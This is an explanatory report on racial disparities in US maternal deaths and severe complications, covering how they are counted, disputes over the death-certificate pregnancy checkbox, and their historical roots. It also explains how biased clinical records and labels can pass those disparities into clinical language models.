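# Racial bias in US maternal health and how it enters clinical records, labels and language models

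## Basic terms for maternal outcomes, health records and clinical language models

Racial bias in US maternal health is the unequal treatment of pregnant women and new mothers according to race, together with the wider inequalities that affect their health before they reach a hospital. Its best-known sign is the gap in deaths. *Maternal Mortality Rates in the United States, 2024* (Hoyert, National Center for Health Statistics, 2026) reports 44.8 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births among Black women and 14.2 among White women. *Maternal Mortality Trends in the United States* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that the rate among American Indian or Alaska Native women was in some years more than three times that of other groups except Black women, though the figures for American Indian or Alaska Native women are based on small numbers.

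Doctors, nurses and clerks document a woman's care in an electronic health record. Developers train software on large collections of these records to predict complications or draft new notes. If care, or the way staff describe it, differs by race for reasons unrelated to patients' health, the software can reproduce that difference.

### Maternal deaths and severe complications

A maternal death is the death of a woman during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end, from a condition caused or worsened by the pregnancy or its management. Deaths from accidents or coincidental illnesses do not count. The World Health Organization (WHO) report *Trends in maternal mortality estimates 2000 to 2023* (2025) separates direct deaths, such as those from hemorrhage or complications of anesthesia, from indirect deaths, in which pregnancy aggravates an existing condition such as heart or kidney disease.

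A pregnancy-related death is defined like a maternal death, but the window extends to one year after the end of pregnancy. The longer window matters because intensive care can keep a woman alive past the sixth week before she dies of a complication. US agencies use this one-year definition, but WHO uses "pregnancy-related death" for any death within 42 days, whatever the cause.

Statisticians report both kinds of death per 100,000 live births. For maternal deaths in 2024, that is 649 ÷ 3,628,934 × 100,000 = 17.9. US agencies call this a rate, but it is strictly a ratio because the deaths include women who had no live birth, such as those who die of an ectopic pregnancy (one that implants outside the womb). The number of pregnancies would make a better denominator, but no US source counts them all, as Steenland, Mercon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pregnancy- and Abortion-Related Mortality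 in the US, 2018-2021*. The mismatch looks small, since 130 of the 4,945 pregnancy-related deaths they identified from death certificates for 2018-2021 carried codes for ectopic or molar pregnancy, miscarriage or abortion.

Severe maternal morbidity (SMM) is a life-threatening complication of childbirth, and it is far more common than maternal death. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counts a delivery stay as SMM if the codes the hospital assigned to it include at least one of 21 indicators. Some indicators are diagnoses, such as sepsis, heart attack or eclampsia (seizures linked to high blood pressure in pregnancy), and others are procedures, such as hysterectomy or mechanical ventilation.

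The list includes blood transfusion, but CDC leaves it out of the standard count and suggests examining it separately. Among 594,056 deliveries in *Using Longitudinally Linked Data to Measure Severe Maternal Morbidity* (2022), 3,947 met the definition without transfusion and 9,593 met it with transfusion. Adding hospital stays during pregnancy and in the six weeks after birth raised the number of cases by a further 21.9%. *Statistical Brief #312* (2024), from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), found that 76% of cases in 2021 rested on a single indicator, so omitting one code can often remove a woman from the count.

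### Three US sources on deaths

The National Center for Health Statistics calculates the official maternal mortality rate from death certificates. The certificate has a checkbox for recent pregnancy, and the center counts deaths whose underlying cause falls within a set range of codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD).

CDC's Pregnancy Mortality Surveillance System, which began in 1986, covers the full year after pregnancy. According to CDC's *About the Data*, the system starts with death records and adds the matching birth or fetal death record where one exists, and medical epidemiologists then judge whether each death was pregnancy-related.

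Maternal mortality review committees are state or local panels that examine deaths one by one. They can draw on medical and social service records as well as death certificates. CDC's *About Maternal Mortality Review Committees* lists six decisions the committees make on each case, including whether the death was preventable. Their procedures differ from state to state, which limits national comparison. Their assessment of a woman's care also depends partly on what her clinicians wrote down.

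### Race, and what kind of gap it marks

Race in these sources is a recorded social category. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the categories for federal data, and its *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) calls them "socio-political constructs". It lists seven as a minimum: White, Black or African American, Asian, American Indian or Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, Middle Eastern or North African, and Hispanic or Latino. The National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) likewise finds no genetic basis for race, though it notes that scientists still disagree about using race in medical decisions. Race can still predict health because it affects where people live, what they earn and how others treat them.

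The 1977 federal standard for recording race told agencies to classify people of mixed descent by their "recognition in [the] community", and the 1997 revision emphasized self-identification, according to the Congressional Research Service. Documents about the same woman can still list different races. For a pregnancy-related death, CDC takes race from the linked birth or fetal death record if there is one. Otherwise it uses the death certificate, which other people complete.

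A difference is any measured gap between groups. In 2024, for example, the maternal mortality rate was 62.3 for women aged 40 and over and 13.7 for women under 25, and much of that gap reflects age itself. A disparity is a difference linked to social advantage, which *Health disparities and health equity* (Braveman, 2006) ties to wealth, power and prestige. The gap in deaths between Black and White women is a disparity.

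An inequity is an unfair gap that people could avoid or remedy. Calling a gap an inequity requires a value judgment as well as evidence about causes, so Bergen, Kirkby and colleagues (2025), in *Writing about health inequality*, advise authors to give the measured gap first and then the grounds for thinking it unfair. Identical treatment does not rule out an inequity. If high blood pressure is twice as common in one group of mothers as in another, giving both groups the same number of blood pressure checks may leave more illness undetected in the first group.

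### What a maternity record contains

A maternity record covers most of a year, from the first prenatal visit to the checks after birth, and is often stored in more than one institution's system. Much of it is free text, known as clinical notes. Obstetricians and midwives write up visits, admissions and deliveries. Nurses write triage notes and regular entries during labor, and anesthesiologists and social workers add their own notes. Clinicians also copy text from earlier notes into new ones, so a remark from the first visit may appear again in the notes at delivery.

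Clinicians choose some diagnosis codes from menus during care. After discharge, professional coders read the notes and assign the ICD codes that the hospital uses for billing. SMM counts depend on these billing codes. Coders work from what clinicians documented, so a run of high blood pressure readings is not coded as preeclampsia, the pregnancy disorder that can lead to eclampsia, unless a clinician has recorded that diagnosis.

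Laboratory machines send many test results straight to the record, while nurses enter or confirm blood pressure, pain scores and estimates of blood loss. A result exists only if somebody ordered the test or took the measurement, so these numbers depend on staff decisions even though they look more objective than the notes.

The demographic fields hold age, address, insurance, language and race. Registration clerks usually fill them in by asking the patient or sometimes by looking at her. Some patients enter the information themselves on a form or website.

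### From a note to a risk score

Clinical natural language processing (clinical NLP) is software that extracts facts from clinical text, classifies the text, uses it to make predictions, or generates new clinical text. For example, the software might process a triage nurse's note about Dana, an invented patient who comes to an emergency department six days after giving birth: "Severe headache for two days, BP 158/102, denies vision changes."

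A program called a tokenizer first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Headache" may stay whole, while a rarer word such as "preeclampsia" may break into several pieces. Each token corresponds to a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. The model then recalculates every vector using the others around it, so "vision changes" after "denies" ends up with different numbers from the same words on their own. The result is one vector for the whole note, *h*, which the model converts into a score between 0 and 1:

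p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here *w* and *b* are numbers set by training. Suppose Dana's score is 0.2, which means an estimated 20% chance of a severe complication within 42 days of the birth.

To train the model, developers collect thousands of old notes and match each to a label, the recorded outcome that the model should predict. The label is 1 if the hospital coded a severe complication in that period and 0 if it did not. The training program computes a penalty for each note, equal to −ln(p) when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when it is 0, where p is the model's score. For a score of 0.2, the penalty is 1.61 if the label is 1 and 0.22 if it is 0. The program adjusts the model's numbers slightly to lower the total penalty, then repeats this many times.

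Dana's note may later become a training example. If a doctor sends her home with a painkiller and nobody codes the complication that follows, her label will be 0, and training will lower the model's scores for similar notes. Label bias occurs when such errors are more common in one group than in another.

Most current systems start with a language model that developers have already trained to predict hidden or upcoming tokens in a very large body of text. A model that writes, such as one that drafts discharge summaries, predicts one token at a time. When developers train it on clinical notes, the label at each step is the token the clinician wrote, so the penalty is lowest when the model reproduces clinicians' phrasing.

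### How to judge the scores

Suppose a hospital telephones every patient whose score is above 0.1. The invented counts below show what might happen among 1,000 women.

| | Had the complication | Did not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a model flags. If 50 patients have a condition and the model flags 40 of them, its sensitivity is 80%. WHO applies the same measure to death registration, as the share of true maternal deaths that officials classify correctly. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are true cases. If the model flags 100 patients in total, including those 40, its positive predictive value is 40%.

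Positive predictive value falls steeply when an outcome is rare. Suppose the model still flagged the same share of women with the outcome and the same share of women without it, but the outcome were death, at the 2024 rate of 17.9 per 100,000. Only about one flag in 440 would be correct. This is one reason to train models on severe complications instead of deaths.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risk and the observed rate. In the table, 40% of flagged women had the complication, so a well-calibrated model would give them an average score of 0.4. A model that gave them an average of 0.6 would overstate their risk, even if it flagged the same women and so had the same sensitivity and positive predictive value.

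All three measures depend on knowing who had the complication, but developers usually know only what the hospital recorded. If coders had recorded only 30 of the 40 cases among the 100 flagged women, a model that gave those women an average score of 0.3 would look perfectly calibrated against the codes but understate their true risk by a quarter.

### The chain from history to decisions

Bias can pass from society into software through a series of steps. Past laws and medical practices influenced where families live and which hospitals serve them. Living conditions and care affect which women fall ill and which survive. Staff describe the women and their illnesses in notes and codes. Developers take labels from those codes to train a model, and hospitals use the model to help decide whom to call back and whom to send home. Those decisions change the care women receive, and staff record the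 results in later notes and codes.

Each link needs its own evidence, because a large gap in deaths does not prove that a model is less accurate for Black women. A model can also be less accurate for them in a hospital where outcomes are equal.

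## Deaths and severe complications by race, and how they are counted

In 2024, Black women accounted for 13% of US births and 33% of maternal deaths. Hoyert counts 212 deaths among Black women, and at the rate for White women there would have been about 67. The table gives the official maternal mortality rate since 2018, in deaths per 100,000 live births. The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) publishes this rate only for the four largest groups, and Hispanic women of any race are counted only in the Hispanic column. The last column is calculated from the underlying counts, so it can differ slightly from the ratio of the rounded rates.

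| Year | All women | Black | White | Hispanic | Asian | Black rate ÷ White rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 17.4 | 37.3 | 14.9 | 11.8 | 13.3 | 2.5 |
| 2019 | 20.1 | 44.0 | 17.9 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 2.5 |
| 2020 | 23.8 | 55.3 | 19.1 | 18.2 | 12.3 | 2.9 |
| 2021 | 32.9 | 69.9 | 26.6 | 28.0 | 16.8 | 2.6 |
| 2022 | 22.3 | 49.5 | 19.0 | 16.9 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| 2023 | 18.6 | 50.3 | 14.5 | 12.4 | 10.7 | 3.5 |
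| 2024 | 17.9 | 44.8 | 14.2 | 12.1 | 18.1 | 3.1 |

Maternal death rates for Black, White and Hispanic women peaked in 2021, the second year of the COVID-19 pandemic. The Hispanic rate had more than doubled since 2018 and briefly passed the White rate. By 2024 the White and Hispanic rates were back near their 2018 levels, but the Black rate was still a fifth higher than in 2018.

Between the 2021 peak and 2024, the gap between the Black and White maternal death rates narrowed from 43 to 31 deaths per 100,000 births, but the ratio of the Black rate to the White rate rose from 2.6 to 3.1. The ratio jumped in 2023 because the White rate fell from 19.0 to 14.5 while the Black rate barely changed. *Maternal Mortality Rates in the United States, 2023* (Hoyert, 2025) reports that the drop in the White rate was significant.

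Government sources disagree about whether the Black maternal mortality rate fell significantly from 2023 to 2024. The Congressional Research Service describes the fall from 50.3 to 44.8 as statistically significant, but Hoyert, whose figures it used, reports that it was not. A rough check supports Hoyert. For rare events, the standard error of a rate is about the rate divided by the square root of the number of deaths. With 247 deaths in 2023 and 212 in 2024, the standard errors are 50.3 ÷ √247 = 3.2 and 44.8 ÷ √212 = 3.1, which gives a standard error of about 4.5 for the difference. The fall of 5.5 is about 1.2 times that standard error, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96 times.

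The rise in the Black rate since 2018 also falls just short of statistical significance by the same test. The 2024 ratio of 3.1 has a margin of error from about 2.6 to 3.8, so year-to-year changes in the ratio should be interpreted cautiously, but the threefold gap itself is far too large to be due to chance.

Age does not explain the gap either. Black mothers are younger on average than White mothers. Women under 25 accounted for 26% of births to Black women in 2024 and 17% of births to White women. Within each age band, the rate for Black women was 2.5 to 3.4 times the rate for White women. Black women under 25 had a rate of 28.4, more than double the 13.0 for White women aged 25 to 39. If Black mothers had the same mix of ages as White mothers but kept their own rates at each age, their overall rate would be about 45.3 instead of 44.8.

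### American Indian and Alaska Native women

NCHS publishes no separate rate for American Indian and Alaska Native women because their numbers are too small to meet its reliability standard. CDC's Pregnancy Mortality Surveillance System, which covers the full year after pregnancy, uses a looser standard and gives a ratio for any group with at least eight deaths. Its 2024 figures, charted by the Congressional Research Service, are 54.6 pregnancy-related deaths per 100,000 live births for American Indian and Alaska Native women, 45.0 for Black women, 26.4 for women of more than one race, 15.0 for Asian women, 13.9 for Hispanic women and 13.6 for White women. The ratio for American Indian and Alaska Native women is four times the ratio for White women, and the ratio for Black women is 3.3 times as high.

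The maternal death ratio for American Indian and Alaska Native women went from 63.4 in 2020 to 118.7 in 2021 and 54.4 in 2022. CDC gave none for 2023 because there were too few deaths. Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women have a ratio only for 2021, 111.7. A handful of deaths can change these ratios a lot, so combining several years gives a better guide than any single year.

The American Indian and Alaska Native ratio is also uncertain because it covers only some of the women who identify that way, apart from any errors in recording their race. According to CDC, the 2024 data do not include North Dakota or South Dakota, both of which have large Native populations. CDC also counts every woman of Hispanic origin as Hispanic and puts non-Hispanic women who report several races in a separate group.

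Researchers have pooled several years of data to get around the small numbers. *Pregnancy-Related Deaths in the US, 2018-2022*, published in 2025, puts the age-standardized rate for the five years at 106.3 per 100,000 live births for American Indian and Alaska Native women and 76.9 for Black women. Both figures are well above CDC's for most of the same years, probably partly because the study includes deaths between six weeks and a year after pregnancy without the case-by-case review that CDC's epidemiologists carry out. In both sources, though, American Indian and Alaska Native women have the highest rate or close to it.

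### Causes, timing and preventability

*Differences Between Urban and Rural Counties in Pregnancy-Related Deaths* (Busacker, Njie and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 7,357 deaths from 2015 to 2024 in CDC's surveillance data. The most common causes in both urban and rural counties were cardiovascular conditions (including disease of the heart muscle) and infection or sepsis. Most of the women who died lived in urban counties, but the ratio of deaths to births was highest in rural counties for most racial and ethnic groups.

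Infection's place on that list is largely due to the pandemic, because CDC counts COVID-19 deaths under infection. *Trends in Pregnancy-Related Mortality in the United States*, which covers 2005 to 2024, estimates that the ratio for infection or sepsis rose by 86% a year between 2018 and 2021, to more than six times its 2018 level. It then fell by about half each year until 2024. Deaths from hemorrhage, which hospitals can often treat, rose by almost 7% a year from 2017 to 2024, or nearly 60% in total, and the increase continued after the pandemic.

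Neither national system reliably counts deaths connected with mental illness and drug use. According to NCHS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the official rate never includes suicides or overdoses, even the suicide of a woman with postpartum depression. CDC's epidemiologists consider such deaths but, as Busacker and colleagues note, they usually lack the information to decide whether pregnancy played a part. The same is true of homicides and deaths from cancer.

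Maternal mortality review committees have more information because they can interview a woman's family as well as read her records, according to the Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine's *Assessing and using maternal mortality data* (2026). But they have no national criteria for deciding when a suicide or overdose is related to pregnancy, and some do not review homicides.

The leading cause of maternal death depends on the source and differs by race. In data from maternal mortality review committees for 2017 to 2019, the leading cause was heart conditions among Black women, mental health conditions among White and Hispanic women, and hemorrhage among Asian women. A count that leaves out suicides and overdoses therefore omits a larger share of deaths among White women than among Black women, which probably makes the Black-to-White ratio of death rates somewhat larger than it would be in a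 full count.

According to the Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine, nearly a third of pregnancy-related deaths occur between 43 days and a year after the pregnancy ends. The official maternal mortality rate excludes all of these deaths. Many women who die in this period are no longer under the care of the team that delivered the baby.

Only the committees judge whether a death was preventable, and they found that 87% of deaths in 2021 were. They count a death as preventable if there was at least some chance that reasonable changes involving the patient, her clinicians, the hospital, the health system or the community could have averted it. A missed diagnosis meets this definition, and a lack of transport to a clinic may too, so the 87% does not measure how often clinicians made mistakes.

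Committees in 46 states contributed data on deaths in 2021. According to the Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine, the committees' findings showed that discrimination, obesity and mental health conditions, including substance use disorders, played a part in these deaths. Discrimination is hard to judge after the fact because a committee can identify it only if a record or interview contains evidence of it.

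### The pregnancy checkbox

The official count for 2019 was 754 maternal deaths during pregnancy or within six weeks of its end. CDC's epidemiologists, who count deaths up to a year after pregnancy, found only 661 that were pregnancy-related. The shorter window should not give the higher count, and much of the discrepancy comes from the death certificate's question about current or recent pregnancy.

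The question offers five answers: not pregnant within the past year, pregnant at the time of death, pregnant within 42 days of death, pregnant 43 days to a year before death, and unknown. States began adding it in 2003 because the doctors, coroners and medical examiners who certify deaths often did not mention pregnancy in the cause of death. According to NCHS, earlier studies had found that the written causes missed as many as half of all maternal deaths.

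States added the pregnancy checkbox to their death certificates at different times, the last in 2017. During those years, the national maternal mortality rate could rise because more women were dying or because more states were using the checkbox. NCHS published no official rate between 2007 and 2018, and it still advises against comparing rates from before and after the change.

The checkbox solved one problem but created another, because ticking it by mistake can cause an ordinary death from heart disease to be counted as maternal. Under the coding rules, a death receives a maternal code if the certifier ticks "pregnant at time of death" or "within 42 days", unless the cause was accidental or incidental. *Good News* (2024), a press release from the publisher Elsevier, reports that in 2013, certificates for 147 women aged 85 or older recorded a pregnancy at death or in the year before.

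NCHS changed its rules for deaths from 2018 onward. If the woman was 45 or older, it now ignores the pregnancy checkbox and counts the death as maternal only if the written cause mentions pregnancy or a related condition. For younger women, a checked box can still be enough to count the death as maternal. NCHS also requires states to verify doubtful entries and compare some death certificates with birth and fetal death records.

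*Pregnant?* (Catalano, Davis and colleagues, 2020) reports a check of the pregnancy checkbox on death certificates in four states. Health departments in Georgia, Louisiana, Michigan and Ohio tried to match the death certificates of women of reproductive age who died in 2016 with birth or fetal death records from 2015 and 2016. A match established that the woman had recently been pregnant. When the box was ticked but no record matched, three of the states contacted the person who had certified the death, and the fourth searched medical records.

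The search found 467 certificates with a tick, a match or both. Of these, 255 had a match. The other 212 had only a tick, and follow-up confirmed a pregnancy in 80 of them, ruled it out in 97 and left 35 unresolved. The table leaves out the unresolved cases, and the researchers estimated its largest number by subtraction.

| | Checkbox indicated pregnancy | Checkbox did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
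| Pregnant within the past year | 207 | 128 | 335 |
| Not pregnant | 97 | 10,539 | 10,636 |

Certifiers ticked the pregnancy checkbox for 207 of the 335 women who had been pregnant, a sensitivity of 62%. They ticked it for 304 women in total, so its positive predictive value was 68%. They ticked it for fewer than 1% of the women who had not been pregnant, but those women made up nearly all the deaths, so nearly a third of the ticks were wrong.

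The certifier had chosen "unknown" for 63% of the missed pregnancies and had stated that the woman was not pregnant for only about a third. If only the cases marked "not pregnant" count as errors, sensitivity rises to 83%. A death with a missed pregnancy could still enter the official rate if the certifier mentioned the pregnancy in the written cause.

The women in the false cases were older, with a median age of 44, compared with 29 for the women who had been pregnant. All 28 women aged 50 or over were false cases. Physicians certified 39% of the deaths but 76% of the false cases, and medical examiners certified 2% of the false cases. Coders had given 43 of the 97 false cases a code that would count toward the maternal mortality rate.

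About 40% of ticks on Black women's certificates were wrong, compared with about 29% on White women's, a ratio of 1.39 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.94). This is weak evidence that race itself affected the error, because the comparison does not adjust for age or type of certifier and the interval includes 1.00, or no difference.

The checkbox may exaggerate the gap in deaths. If wrong ticks still made up the same shares of the official count, removing them would lower the 2024 ratio of Black to White maternal death rates from 3.1 to about 2.7. The effect today should be smaller, because women over 44 made up 46% of the false cases and NCHS no longer relies on the box for that age group.

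A national re-examination of death certificates from 2016 and 2017 suggests that the standard method understated the gap between Black and White women. The American Hospital Association (2021) reported that researchers found a maternal mortality rate 3.5 times as high for Black women as for White women, compared with 2.5 times under the standard method. They also found similar rates for Hispanic and White women, whereas earlier analyses had shown a lower rate for Hispanic women.

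When the checkbox adds false cases to both groups, it can make the ratio between their death rates look smaller, even if the group with the higher rate has more false cases. As an invented example, suppose the true rates were 28 and 8 deaths per 100,000 births, a ratio of 3.5, and wrongly ticked boxes added 12 to the first rate and 8 to the second. The recorded rates would be 40 and 16, a ratio of 2.5.

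The national rereading and the four-state study imply different patterns of error, partly because they tested different things. Catalano and colleagues checked whether the woman had been pregnant. A ticked box can be correct about the pregnancy and still lead to a death being wrongly counted as maternal, because the pregnancy may have had nothing to do with the cause. It is unclear whether the checkbox makes the racial gap look too large or too small, but neither correction brings the gap close to zero.

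How much the checkbox inflates the total is also uncertain. *Improving US maternal mortality reporting by analyzing literal text on death certificates* examined 1,691 deaths that the official system had classed as maternal in 2016 and 2017. Only about 36% of the certificates mentioned pregnancy or recent birth in the written cause. The rest were coded as maternal because of the checkbox alone. Their most common causes were circulatory disease and cancer, which is similar to the pattern among all women of reproductive age who die of natural causes. Among deaths between six weeks and a year after pregnancy, 80% were classed as maternal because of the checkbox alone. This is a reason to be cautious about any high rate that includes late deaths without individual review.

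Certifiers' error rates may also differ between states, which could explain some of the variation in official maternal mortality rates. For 2020 to 2024, these ranged from 10.8 deaths per 100,000 live births in California to 41.8 in Tennessee. A study of Texas deaths in 2012 found no evidence of pregnancy in half of the cases where the pregnancy checkbox was ticked.

### The dispute over the national rate

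In 2024 the epidemiologist K. S. Joseph and colleagues argued that the apparent rise in US maternal mortality was an artifact of the pregnancy checkbox on death certificates. Rutgers' *CDC Sharply Overestimates Maternal Death Rate, New Study Finds* reports that they compared 1999–2002 with 2018–2021 using two methods. With the official method, the rate rose from 9.65 to 23.6 deaths per 100,000 live births. When they counted only deaths for which the certifier had mentioned pregnancy among the causes, it rose only from 10.2 to 10.4.

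Joseph and colleagues also found signs that the official count included deaths with little connection to pregnancy. *Good News* reports that maternal deaths among women with cancer increased 46-fold between the two periods. Death certificates for women counted because of the checkbox were also more likely to list only one cause, which suggests careless certification, since certifiers should list the whole sequence of causes. Deaths from several direct complications of pregnancy, including preeclampsia and infection, had fallen.

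In its answers to common questions, NCHS accepts that wrongly ticked pregnancy checkboxes cause an overcount, but adds that the system still misses some maternal deaths. It defends including some cancer deaths on the ground that pregnancy can delay or reduce a woman's treatment. NCHS also reports that before the checkbox was introduced, certifiers often failed to write down the pregnancy. This is relevant to the stricter method, which depends on them doing so.

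For this reason, 10.4 is better read as a lower limit than as the true rate. The finding of a stable trend is stronger because the same rule applies to both periods, but it assumes that certifiers were equally likely to mention the pregnancy in the written cause in both. Some may have stopped doing so once they had a box to tick, and the stricter method would then miss more deaths in the later period.

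Joseph and colleagues later corrected their own rates for missed and false cases. Zeitlin (2025), in *Perinatal Epidemiology When Data Are Imperfect*, reports the corrected rates as 16.7 for 1999–2002 and 16.1 for 2018–2021. The trend remained flat, but the rates were more than 50% higher than in the original paper.

CDC's surveillance data provide a check on these estimates. They include 3,442 pregnancy-related deaths for 2018 to 2021, or about 23 per 100,000 births, counting deaths up to a year after pregnancy. If nearly a third of them occurred after the sixth week, the rate without those deaths is about 16, close to the corrected estimate. The check is rough because the one-third share comes from committee data, which include suicides and overdoses that the surveillance system mostly leaves out. Still, it suggests that the official figure of more than 23 for the same years was too high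 and the stricter figure of 10.4 too low.

The stricter method changes the death rates much more than the racial gap. It cuts the 2018–2021 rate for Black women by more than half, from 51.3 in the official counts to 23.8, and the rate for all other women by a similar share. Black women's rate was about 2.7 times that of all other women combined in the official counts, and about 2.9 times under the stricter method. Cande Ananth, the senior author of the Joseph paper, said that Black women remained at much higher risk and called for efforts against structural racism.

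Zeitlin quotes the obstetrician Elliott Main, who wrote that every version of the measure shows at least a threefold gap for Black and Native American mothers. His claim is slightly too strong, since the official ratio between Black and White women was 2.5 in 2018 and 2019. But critics and defenders of the Joseph paper agree that the disparity is large and persistent. *Pregnancy-related death rates by county, race, and ethnicity in the US, 2000–2019* likewise concludes from local data that the checkbox may have raised the recorded rates but cannot account for the differences between groups.

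Some of the disagreement would remain even if every checkbox were filled in correctly. More women now enter pregnancy with chronic illness, and when a woman dies of a heart condition, it is often unclear whether pregnancy worsened it or she would have died anyway. This is harder to judge the longer after the birth she dies. Some researchers therefore prefer to count all deaths within a year of pregnancy, whatever the cause. The Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine objects that such a broad count could draw attention away from causes that maternity services can prevent, such as hemorrhage and infection.

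### Severe complications

Counts of severe maternal morbidity (SMM) avoid the problems of the death certificate, but there is disagreement over whether to include blood transfusion, which CDC leaves out of its standard measure. In the linked delivery records described earlier, transfusion was the only indicator in 59% of SMM cases when it was included.

The argument for leaving transfusions out of the count of severe complications is that the billing code does not distinguish one unit of blood from ten. Some women need a transfusion because they were anemic before labor, even though they lost an ordinary amount of blood. Hospitals also differ in how reliably they code the procedure, so a change in coding can look like a change in women's health.

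Severe hemorrhage is among the most common life-threatening complications of birth, and for some women a transfusion code is the only sign of it in the billing data. Leaving transfusions out of the count of severe complications excludes these women along with the mild cases. A compromise is to count only transfusions of four or more units, a threshold hospitals use to trigger a review of a woman's care. This requires blood bank records or the woman's chart, because billing data don't include the number of units.

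Whether transfusions are counted can change the racial gap in severe maternal morbidity (SMM) as well as the total. Anemia in pregnancy is more common among Black women, so counting transfusions adds more Black women whose bleeding was not severe. It also adds more Black women who bled severely but had no other indicator of SMM. National studies have generally found SMM rates for Black women 1.5 to 2 times those for White women, depending on the year and the definition. This relative gap is smaller than the gap in deaths. That may mean that Black women are both more likely to develop a severe complication and more likely to die once they have one, but the two measures cover different periods and come from different records.

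Severe maternal morbidity (SMM) is easier to compare by race than maternal death because it is dozens of times more common. The 212 maternal deaths among Black women in 2024 were spread across the country, and few hospitals had more than one. A state or large hospital system has enough SMM cases to compare groups within its own data.

### Gaps in surveillance since 2024

The official rate for a given year appears within about fifteen months. Review committees take two to three years or longer, so their most detailed findings describe care given before the latest changes in law, staffing and hospital services.

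Ms. Magazine's *The Data We Don’t Collect Is Killing Women* (2025) reported that Texas officials had put off reviewing maternal deaths from 2022 and 2023, citing a backlog. The magazine, which campaigns for abortion rights, accused them of avoiding scrutiny of the state's abortion laws, and said politics had also obstructed the analysis of deaths in Georgia and Idaho. The missing Texas reviews matter nationally because the state had 571 of the 4,201 maternal deaths that the Congressional Research Service lists for 2020 to 2024, almost 14%. Death certificates still record how many women died in Texas, but they cannot establish which deaths were preventable.

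CDC's surveillance system, in which states take part voluntarily, also lacks data from some areas. It has no 2024 data from North Dakota or South Dakota, and no 2023 or 2024 data from Washington, DC, which has a large Black population.

The Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine points out that maternal mortality review committees often leave Native women out of their published figures because the numbers are so small that publishing them could compromise confidentiality. Small states may be unable to report causes of death by race at all. Pooling several years of data helps, but it mixes the pandemic with the years around it. Congress reauthorized the federal program that supports the committees in February 2026, but state law still governs which records most of them can obtain.

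Deaths are also becoming harder to compare across countries. The United States left WHO on January 22, 2026, and has suspended work on the new edition of the International Classification of Diseases. NCHS will continue to code deaths under the older edition while other countries move to the new one.

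## Historical sources of the inequity

*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Maternal Mortality in the United States* (MacDorman, Thoma and colleagues, 2021) reports that in 1933, the first year in which every state reported maternal deaths, the rate was about 1,000 deaths per 100,000 live births among Black women and 564 among White women. The rate for Black women was 1.8 times the rate for White women, and the ratio has not been that low since 1935.

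### The ratio since the 1930s

The table's rates up to 2000 come from Hoyert's *Maternal Mortality and Related Concepts* (2007), and the 2024 rates are the official ones given earlier. All are deaths per 100,000 live births. The ratios here use the rounded rates, so the 2024 ratio is 3.2 instead of the 3.1 calculated earlier from the underlying counts.

| Year | Black | White | Black rate ÷ White rate | Black rate − White rate |
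|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 954.8 | 530.6 | 1.8 | 424 |
| 1940 | 781.7 | 319.8 | 2.4 | 462 |
| 1950 | 223.0 | 61.1 | 3.6 | 162 |
| 1960 | 103.6 | 26.0 | 4.0 | 78 |
| 1970 | 59.8 | 14.4 | 4.2 | 45 |
| 1980 | 21.5 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 15 |
| 1990 | 22.4 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 17 |
| 2000 | 22.0 | 7.5 | 2.9 | 15 |
| 2024 | 44.8 | 14.2 | 3.2 | 31 |

Childbirth became far safer for both Black and White women. A Black woman giving birth in 1980 was about one twenty-fifth as likely to die as a White woman had been in 1935. The rise in recorded maternal mortality between 2000 and 2024 does not reliably measure change, because states added the pregnancy checkbox to their death certificates during that period.

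CDC's *Differences in Maternal Mortality Among Black and White Women* reports that from 1940 to 1990 the maternal mortality rate fell by 97.6% for Black women and 98.2% for White women. Although these declines were almost equal, they left the Black rate at 2.4% of its original level and the White rate at 1.8%, so the ratio of the Black rate to the White rate grew by a third (2.4 ÷ 1.8 = 1.33), from 2.4 to 3.3. CDC's ratio for 1990 is lower than the one in the table because CDC averaged three years and classified births by the race of the child instead of the mother.

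Most of the increase in the ratio of Black to White maternal mortality took place between 1935 and 1950, when the White rate fell by 88% and the Black rate by 77%. The ratio had already reached 2.4 in 1940 and 2.7 in 1945, although the Commonwealth Fund's *Maternal Mortality in the United States* dates the widening to the years after World War II. The Commonwealth Fund also gives a ratio of 1.8 for 1915, but the birth records for that year covered only ten northern states and Washington, DC, while most Black women lived in the South.

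New drugs explain part of the early widening of the gap in maternal mortality between Black and White women. Sulfa drugs, the first effective treatment for infections after childbirth, came into use in the United States in 1937. Jayachandran, Lleras-Muney and Smith (2010), in *Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality*, estimated that these drugs reduced maternal mortality by 24% to 36% by 1943, and found that White patients benefited more than Black patients.

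The oldest ratios are probably a little too high. A federal test in 1940 found that local officials had registered about 94% of White births but only about 82% of births in other groups, most of which were Black. Missing births inflate a death rate. If officials registered every death, correcting for the missing births would lower the 1940 ratio from 2.4 to about 2.1, and the later widening would be larger than the table shows.

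### Surgery on enslaved women

From late 1845 to 1849 the surgeon J. Marion Sims operated repeatedly on enslaved women in a small hospital behind his home in Montgomery, Alabama. The women had vesicovaginal fistulas, which are holes between the bladder and the vagina that leak urine constantly. These form when a baby's skull presses the mother's tissue against her pelvis during a long labor and cuts off blood to the tissue, which dies and falls away. Doctors had no proven cure at the time, according to *A Pioneer in Women's Health, Dr. James Marion Sims (1813-1883)*.

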